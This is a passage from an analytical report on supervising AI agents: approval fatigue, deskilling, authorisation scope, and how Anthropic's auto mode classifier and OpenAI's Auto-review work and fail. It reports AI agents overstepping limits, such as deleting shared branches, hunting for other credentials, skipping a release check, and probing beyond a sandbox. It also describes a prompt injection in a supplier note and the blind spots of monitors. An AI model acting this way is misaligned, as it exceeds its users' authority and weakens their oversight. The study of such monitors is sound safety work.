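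They also recommend letting users rule out a whole approach as well as refuse a single action. If the manager refuses to let an agent edit one purchase order, the agent may try another. By rejecting the plan, she can tell it to leave all orders alone.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping).

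Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also have learned to recognise when it needs help. Among the company's own employees, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The same figures could also reflect growing neglect. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer object by refusing one and can only interrupt, so some of the rise in interruptions may replace refusals. Also, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares hold for experienced users, only about 3% of their turns include an interruption that corrects or informs the agent.

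Other changes could have produced the same pattern. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to choose the setting they had wanted all along. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who disliked working with the agent may have stopped before their 750th session.

Neither rate shows whether users stop the agent at the right moments. Anthropic could test this by showing new and experienced users a harmless imitation of a dangerous action and comparing how many in each group stop it. A user who is watching also needs enough time to react. She can interrupt a long task that is going wrong, but a deletion may finish before she has read the line announcing it.

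This style of supervision suits programming because programmers can test the finished work. An accounts department has no quick way to check whether it owed the extra £120, so interrupting the software halfway through a batch would do little good.

### Three approvals and one confusing screen

Human approval can also fail without any AI. In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. According to a 2021 federal court judgment, a contractor entered the payment, a colleague checked it and a senior Citibank manager gave the final approval.

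To keep the loan's principal inside the bank, the contractor had to fill in three fields on the payment screen. He filled in one, and all three people handling the payment believed that was enough. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. The interest did have to leave the bank, so the warning would also have made sense for the correct payment. Citibank noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders kept about $500 million until an appeals court ruled for the bank in 2022.

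The three approvals weren't independent, because all three people misunderstood the screen in the same way. Two checks by a single agent have the same problem. A fourth person with the same misunderstanding would also have approved the payment, however carefully he looked. A line reading "$900 million will leave the bank" would probably have helped more than a fourth approver.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the effect of showing reviewers more information on the screen. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can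 refuse for the right reason only if she knows how the agent made the file.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions about such requests, half of them harmful, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
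| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, and the uncertainty range included no effect. It didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either of the two fullest screens.

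Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of harmful requests in a test where half of all requests were harmful. Someone who sees one bad request in 23, as the invented firm's clerk does, has less reason to be suspicious. The test's twelve decisions were also too few to cause much fatigue. The fullest screen took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which would add nearly two hours to a day with 400 requests. Such screens are practical only if a firm asks people to decide much less often.

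### Losing the ability to check

A clerk who reviews only what the software sends her gets less practice at judging invoices herself. Bainbridge described the same problem among plant operators. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automatic process may have become an inexperienced one. She usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than normal.

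Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations the doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

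This was an observational study, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may have kept the skill but searched less actively once they were used to the software pointing things out. Either lost skill or less active searching would be a problem for a firm that relies on its clerks when the software fails.

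New employees may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. She argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. A clerk hired after the invented firm automated its approvals would see held invoices all day but have little idea what an ordinary year with a supplier looks like.

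Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Clerks at the invented firm can get similar practice from the existing random check of 2,000 approved invoices a year, by judging about 40 a week without the software's help. Bainbridge also warned that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

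### Testing the remedies

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that prompts fell by 84% when commands could run without approval inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage they can do. At that rate, fifty prompts would become eight. If people then did as well as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, they would catch about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%, which is a clear improvement but still means approving about five out of six.

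Reviews therefore have to be better as well as fewer. Reviewing more at once can help if it shows something that smaller reviews hide. A single review of the carton supplier's whole quarter would show the 8.1% price rise that the separate checks missed. The manager's weekly batch is larger still but much less useful, because a list of 2,000 payments doesn't give her a question she can answer.

A review can also come too late. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than only at the end. Replacing many small decisions with a few general ones doesn't help if the general ones are badly chosen. In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and rules people wrote in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions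 than approval of each action or automated review did.

Planted test cases measure how well people review. Anthropic's experiment gave each tester one planted case, and a firm can do the same with invented bad invoices, provided its payment system can't pay them. Suppose the firm plants 50 in a year and the clerk catches 35, or 70%. Her true rate is probably between 56% and 81%. The firm can use this range in Horvitz's rule, which depends on the share of bad invoices a reviewer catches. With a review cost of £4 and a loss of £1,000, the action threshold is between about 0.993 and 0.995.

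Planted cases may also keep people alert, but this is less certain. The firm would have to plant about 410 bad invoices to make one in five held invoices bad, and more than four-fifths of the bad invoices the clerk saw would then be fakes. She might start treating every problem as a test. Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. The firm can still get the measurement, with less risk of these problems, if it plants only a few cases and tells the clerk about each one afterwards.

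Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation has more direct support, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. Explaining the recommendation is less dependable. According to the same research, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the software's answer is easier than working it out alone. A link to the e-mail in which the buyer agreed to pay £120 for delivery would make checking easy, whereas a paragraph about the supplier's excellent record would mostly make approval feel safer.

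Judging first takes longer, because the clerk has to do the whole job herself before she can use the software's answer. The firm could do this for 2,088 held invoices but not for 100,000. It would also get decisions the software hadn't influenced, which it needs to train and test the software.

But the clerk knows that the software has flagged every invoice in her queue, so she isn't judging them blind. The firm could remove that hint by mixing the held invoices with the 2,000 random ones and hiding which are which, but only about one invoice in 45 would then be bad, instead of one in 23, which would make the vigilance problem worse. The firm could try both arrangements for a few months, with the same number of planted invoices in each, and keep the one in which the clerk catches more of them.

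## How an agent is kept within what the user authorised

Even a careful clerk can check only a small part of what an agent does. If the invented firm's agent takes 20 steps to sort out each of the 2,088 invoices the software holds in a year, it takes nearly 42,000 steps in total. For most of them, the firm relies on the agent to stay within its limits, or on other software to stop it if it doesn't.

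### Serving a goal without authority

An agent's authority is what the user or organisation has permitted it to do, which usually covers fewer actions than would help. An overeager action is one meant to help the user but beyond that authority, such as editing a purchase order without permission so that an invoice is paid on time.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents and has published examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a group of shared computers and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

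The table adds two more cases from that log and one that Anthropic reported in August 2026.

| Request or situation | What the agent did | What nobody had authorised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Clean up old branches" | Issued a deletion on the shared server | Deleting other people's copies |
| "Cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the closest name | Deleting that particular job |
| A login failed during a task | Searched the settings files for other credentials | Using access meant for another task |
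| A new version failed a check before release | Tried again with the check switched off | Skipping the check |
| Set up read-only access to billing | Reached for a role with full control of the account | Any access beyond reading |

The user could have prevented the problem with the branches by naming the ones to delete. But the request for read-only access was already precise, and the agent still tried to get more access.

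Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance because it believes a shared file is a test copy. Better information would prevent an honest mistake but may not stop an overeager agent, which may already have all the facts. An observer often can't tell which one happened, because an agent that picks the wrong job has made an honest mistake if it was sure the job was right, but was overeager if it knew it was guessing. Overeager actions are also hard to detect because they look like sensible problem-solving. An agent that tries a second credential after the first one fails is doing what a determined employee might do, possibly also without permission.

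### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets rules for how its models should behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or sharing data), and when the model must stop and ask. The model must stay within the scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and must ask if it needs more room. The scope expires after a set time, and the same limits apply to any agent the model delegates work to.

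At the invented firm, the scope might let an agent read orders, invoices and e-mails and write to the firm's own buyers until five o'clock on Friday. It would not let the agent edit orders or write to suppliers. When the agent reaches the £4,820 invoice, it can ask the buyer about the £120 difference but can't edit the order to remove it.

Side effects matter even when the user has authorised the action. In one example in the document, a user asks the model to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and delete six months of old promotional e-mails. He has clearly authorised the deletion, but in the recommended reply the model still offers to show him the newsletters first and to archive the e-mails so he can get them back. Some users would find this irritating, and OpenAI warns elsewhere in the document that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything.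 The extra question is easier to defend here because the model has to guess which newsletters he doesn't read, and he may not notice a wrong guess for months.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. It also makes the control of side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. In the 2025 edition this was a root-level rule, which no user or developer could override. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi regrets the demotion but relays the view that it changes little in practice, given what users could already authorise.

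The new edition tells the model not to get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If the invented firm's agent may not edit an order, it may not ask a purchasing agent to do so either.

Authority to act doesn't always include authority to disclose. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. The model can see an e-mail about an earlier order that mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. The recommended response is to find a restaurant and then ask the user whether to add a note about the allergy. It would be wrong to order without mentioning the allergy, because that ignores a danger, or to add the note without asking, because the user agreed to buy a meal but not to share health information with a new restaurant. Thezvi accepts the principle but finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally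 comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would rarely order it.

Users can also contradict themselves. Someone who has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse may later ask for a lava cake. Under the new rules, the model checks with him first, but places the order if he explicitly sets the earlier instruction aside. thezvi would prefer to let people make such instructions harder to override. For example, a finance manager who has forbidden any payment to a new supplier until someone has phoned them may want the agent to keep to that rule even if she asks it to skip the call on a busy Friday.

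OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company writes such rules, instead of leaving the matter to a capable model's judgement, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make and ambiguity does more harm as models do more on their own. The guidance on side effects still requires the model to weigh caution against finishing the task quickly, so two careful readers could disagree about whether to make a particular deletion. Anthropic's counterpart, a constitution for Claude, relies more on character and virtue and less on rules of action, according to thezvi.

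A published rule doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition of its guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The persistence that lets a model finish a long task also makes it more likely to try to get around a limit. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the edge of their sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it.

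### A second model as the approver

A separate check can stop an agent that ignores its limits. Anthropic released one for Claude Code, called auto mode, in March 2026 and later made it the default. It was meant for people who found manual approval too slow and would otherwise have switched approvals off.

An action can get through auto mode in three ways, as Anthropic describes it:

1. The software approves anything on a fixed list of actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. It also approves actions that match the user's own narrow rules.
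2. It approves edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo those later.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions that pass the filter go ahead. For the rest, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the filter and skip this slower stage.

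The classifier compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. Whatever the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block it, because the deletion is destructive and hard to reverse, no exception covers it, and the user didn't clearly ask for it. The classifier should also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not permission to start fixing.

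The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could persuade it to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read either, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When the researchers added both kinds of material, the classifier got worse at stopping overeager actions. When they gave it only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

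Under this arrangement, if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Since March, Anthropic has given the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives information about what work could be lost.

When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the whole task looks authorised. At the invented firm, an instruction to "update the order to £4,820" would look legitimate to a purchasing agent, even though no employee had requested the change. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the second agent receives it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

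If the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. A mistaken block therefore usually requires only one retry, a much smaller setback than leaving a supplier's invoice in a queue.

While it is on, auto mode also ignores very broad permissions that users have given. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had allowed something nearly as broad, such as any program written in Python. Taken literally, these rules authorise almost everything, but many of these users probably wanted fewer prompts and didn't think about what else they were allowing. Ignoring the rules for this reason puts Anthropic's guess about what users meant ahead of what they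 wrote. Users who meant what they wrote can switch to another mode, where their rules apply again.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This suits people who leave an agent running overnight, but it works against the cautious approach when a request is vague and a question would help. If the agent doesn't ask which branches to clean up, only the classifier is left to catch a wrong guess.

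### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published test results for auto mode in March 2026. It measured false holds on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and false approvals on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions let through | Artificial data leaks let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
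| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning stage cuts false holds to about a twentieth but more than doubles false approvals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are, which the test doesn't measure. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, then for every 100,000 actions the reasoning stage would avoid about 8,100 false holds and let through about 10 more overeager actions, or one for every 800 or so false holds avoided. If a false hold wastes ten seconds, the reasoning stage saves time overall as long as an overeager action takes less than about two hours to fix. A programmer can probably restore a deleted branch in that time, but repairing a damaged customer database could take days.

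In most of the misses that the researchers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one. An accounting agent would make the same error if it took a clerk's "delivery, fine" on a £140 excess as permission to pay the next excess. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

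The permission ledger that Tang and colleagues propose would avoid one form of this error, because an earlier approval changes the ledger only if the user explicitly grants a lasting permission. It wouldn't avoid the other, because something would still have to decide which permissions "clean up the PR" grants before the agent could act, and the classifier got that judgement wrong. Asking the user would settle it but add another prompt.

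The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The fast filter's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs. It may be too favourable, because the researchers adjusted the filter using the same 52 cases.

How the company found the cases matters as much as how many there were. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch. All the cases came from Anthropic employees, who may give clearer or more ambitious instructions than other users.

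The result is still more informative about overeager actions than the tester study, in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, because those commands were clearly dangerous and left little doubt about whether the user had consented to them. Neither figure applies exactly to the current product. The March test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but by November Anthropic's default was Sonnet 5.

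### Comparing sessions that a safety system had flagged

The comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier tries to measure harm in real use instead of in a test. Anthropic used only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data for training and analysis. It had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. On the first scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

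The shares given earlier, 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode, are for unrequested harm with a severity of 7 or more. Auto mode also had a lower share at every other severity level tested. Under manual approval, harm counts as unrequested if the user never asked for the action, even if they clicked "approve" on it. This makes sense because people pay little attention to the approval prompts.

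Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if auto mode prevented no harm. Suppose people run the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 sessions in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if the system flags sessions in which the agent attempted something dangerous but the classifier blocked it, because those sessions would add to the total without adding any harm. If the system flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, the percentages would understate auto mode's advantage. The company doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

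Adjusting for session length could also make auto mode look safer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, and harm per action would be lower than harm per session suggests. Reporting harmful actions per 10,000 actions in each mode would address both problems, though the comparison would still be affected by people choosing manual approval for different kinds of work.

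### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar check, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval for anything that reaches outside it. With Auto-review, a second agent, instead of the user, gives or refuses that approval. The sandbox stays the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, so the agent gains no new permissions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have prompted the user 720 times instead of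 three.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it reviews | Actions that no safe list or narrow rule covers, apart from edits in the project folder | Mainly actions that reach outside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's updates and the results of earlier actions |
| When it stops the agent | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
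| Overeager actions it stopped | 83% of 52 real ones | 90.3% of artificial ones |

The figures in the last row don't show that Auto-review is better. The artificial cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, and invented cases tend to be clearer than real ones. Auto mode stopped 94% of artificial data leaks but only 83% of real overeager actions. Part of that gap may be due to the kind of harm, since a data leak can be easier to recognise than a deletion the user partly asked for.

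The two companies also differ on what information the reviewer should get. OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of earlier actions and can look things up, though it rarely does. It could check who owns a job that an agent is trying to cancel, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But it also receives the agent's own account of its work, and in Anthropic's tests that kind of material made the classifier perform worse. The tests used different models and cases, so they don't show which design is better.

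Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. Trębacz and colleagues use this figure to measure how rarely auto-review blocks requests that users would approve. The figure isn't evidence that the system's decisions are right, because a system that approved everything would score 100%. Some of the refusals may have been better decisions than the users' approvals, since the same article lists tired reviewers and poorly understood commands among the problems with manual approval.

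Actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, so Auto-review depends on where the user sets the sandbox's boundary. If the sandbox includes a folder with the only copy of some data, the agent can delete that data without review. Trębacz and colleagues add that the check doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless.

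When Codex's reviewer refuses an action, the user can select it from a list and approve one more try. According to OpenAI, this approval covers only that exact action, not similar ones later. It therefore can't become a general permission by accident, though the user may have to approve nearly the same action several times. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action.

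When testers deliberately tried to get dangerous actions past the two companies' reviewers, some of the attempts succeeded.

### Keeping some actions out of the reviewer's hands

Because a reviewing model sometimes misjudges consent, some actions need a limit that doesn't depend on its judgement. Auto mode has a category for these called hard denies, which includes sending code or passwords to outside destinations. The classifier should refuse them even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which makes her decision clear. Anthropic explains that organisations can add their own hard denies.

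Some of Anthropic's customers have set similar limits. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto who checks each action himself when he works on live systems. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code before they go out. All three limited automatic approval for actions that affect other people or are hard to undo. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that others are satisfied, but they had no reason to exaggerate their caution.

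The same article cites Gusto, where about 10% of recent sessions included a refusal, as evidence that the classifier is stopping actions it should stop. False refusals alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false refusal. Somebody would have to read a sample of the refusals to estimate how many were right.

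For payments, a product can ask the user to authorise one exact action. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026. Before an agent pays for something, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. This leaves little doubt about what the user has agreed to. It works for a person who buys a few things a week, but the invented firm's manager would need 400 scans a day.

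The firm also can't simply copy a coding agent's boundaries. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder because programmers can see and reverse every change. The firm's purchase orders are inside the accounting program where the agent works, so a rule based on location would let it change an order from £4,700 to £4,820 without a review. A better boundary would depend on what each record is for. The agent could freely edit its own notes and draft messages, but not orders, suppliers' bank details or anything else that other checks rely on. When it finds the £120 difference, it can ask the buyer, who can correct the order himself if he did agree to pay for delivery.

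## Defaults and the user's means of control

Someone has to decide which records an accounting agent may edit, how large an invoice it may approve and when it must ask. Many firms never do, so the software uses its default settings.

### Why people keep the setting they are given

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from pensions. Many American employees can pay part of their salary into a 401(k), a retirement account that their employer runs. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company where new employees had to sign up for the plan until 1998. The company then began enrolling them unless they refused, putting 3% of their salary into a low-risk fund. Employees had the same options in both periods, but participation among recent hires rose from 37% to 86%.

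The default also affected how much people saved. Many of the new employees stayed at 3% and in the low-risk fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, this often cost them part of their employer's matching contribution. The new default helped people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but probably lowered the savings of some who would have joined anyway.

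Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice. The effort of changing a setting can also keep people on the default. Suppose the invented firm's software arrives with automatic approval switched on for invoices up to £5,000. The finance manager may mean to review the setting after the end of the quarter and never do it. She may assume that a vendor with thousands of customers had a good reason for choosing £5,000, although the vendor doesn't know what a false approval costs her. Or she may give up because the relevant options are on three different screens.

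A single clear switch would save the user effort, but she could still postpone the decision or trust the vendor's choice. The vendor could instead make her choose before the software approves anything. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) found that requiring new employees to choose whether to enrol in a pension raised enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with leaving them to sign up on their own.

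Researchers disagree about how large default effects usually are. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about three-quarters. The results varied widely, and defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation.

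Published averages may be too high because journals prefer striking results. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a larger collection of studies on "nudges", which include defaults, reminders and clearer labels. When they corrected for unpublished results, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The collection mixes many techniques, so this doesn't show that defaults have no effect, and unpublished studies can't explain a jump from 37% to 86% in one company's records. But the correction is a good reason not to use 0.68 as a forecast for a new product.

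The long-run effect of automatic enrolment on pension saving is also disputed. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed nine company plans, allowed for people who change jobs and withdraw their savings, and found that automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income in the long run. Similarly, a vendor that switches on automatic approval by default can expect many more firms to use it, but can't infer from that how many more bad invoices those firms will pay.

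### Vendor, administrator or user

A vendor sees how its software performs across many customers, but it doesn't know how much harm a mistake would do to each of them. It may also earn more when customers use the software more. An administrator knows the organisation's policies. The user knows the task best but may never open the settings.

Administrators can set the default for many users at once. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees, including those outside engineering. Anthropic reports that the company made auto mode their default through centrally managed settings. Garner's engineering manager told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without central monitoring would be very dangerous.

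As Anthropic described it in September 2026, a Claude Code terminal session starts in the mode specified by the command that launches it. If the command doesn't specify one, the session uses the mode in a settings file, or the built-in default if no file sets one. An administrator's settings file overrides the user's own, as does a file stored with the project. An administrator can either set the starting mode and still let people switch to auto mode, or remove auto mode altogether.

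A project's file can't turn on auto mode, a sensible restriction because the user may have downloaded the project from a stranger. But if the file specified auto mode, the program also ignored the user's personal setting and used the built-in default, which on some plans was auto mode. Under the documented rules, a user who had chosen manual approval for all her work could therefore end up in auto mode by opening such a project. She would have to check the status bar to notice.

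### How auto mode went from option to default

Auto mode launched in March 2026 as a preview for Team plans, and users had to opt in. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve it first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* told developers to enable it with a command, and it was off by default in the desktop app. Five months later, Anthropic turned it on by default for many users.

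| Time in 2026 | Who it applied to | How new sessions started |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Team plans | Manual, with auto mode as an option |
| 14 August | Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto mode |
| September | Enterprise plans and direct API users | Still manual |
| Late October | Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto mode, according to an announcement of 22 October |
| December | Terminal and VS Code sessions on recent versions | Auto mode, with no limit to particular plans |

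Anthropic said the August change would not affect users who had pinned a default or whose Team administrator had set one. People who had chosen a different default themselves might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. In Anthropic's September documentation, manual approval was still the default for scripts and for people who reach Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock.

Users can opt out of auto mode for one session by pressing Shift+Tab in the terminal or choosing from a menu in the other programs. To opt out permanently, they add a line to a settings file. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode doesn't work. This is a useful precaution because text that misleads Claude can't change the mode that way either.

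Enterprises had more notice but a less certain date. In August Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, and in October it promised to e-mail administrators before doing so. By December, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283. In earlier versions, it was the default only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The new wording appears to include enterprises. An administrator who wants manual approval should set it explicitly, because an update can change the built-in default.

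Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that manual approval had stopped working as a check. People approved nearly every prompt, many had switched the prompts off, and auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Auto mode also lets the agent work for hours without stopping. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, users submitted about 25% more proposed code changes. This increase may partly reflect who adopted auto mode, because people who write a lot of code have the most reason to want fewer prompts. Anthropic also earns money from longer sessions, because it sells the computing they use.

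The consultant Vonk (2026) had moved all his own work to auto mode in June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* he objects that a default differs from a preference because it also applies to everyone who never thought about it. Some of those people were reading their prompts carefully, and they lost a check unless they noticed the change. Users who had set the mode that skips all checks as their default could keep it, so the change did the least for the people who had gone furthest in abandoning review. It did more for those who used manual approval with very broad standing permissions, which auto mode suspends.

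Making auto mode the default also implies that it suits more kinds of work than Anthropic explicitly recommends it for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but a newcomer whose sessions start in auto mode sees one notice about it and may reasonably assume that it suits all her work.

A default can instead depend on the kind of action. In October 2026, Anthropic began testing Claude Duet, an assistant that points out things that need attention and keeps working when the user is away. According to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, Duet asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes data.

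### Giving up control one click at a time

Users also change their own defaults, often without meaning to set a policy. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions that can run programs or delete files. Nearly all of these users had one of the very broad rules that auto mode suspends. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

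Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 62% includes both people who once stopped the program from asking about a harmless test and people who never allow a prompt. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the prompts, but they show that a large share of users had weakened the prompts.

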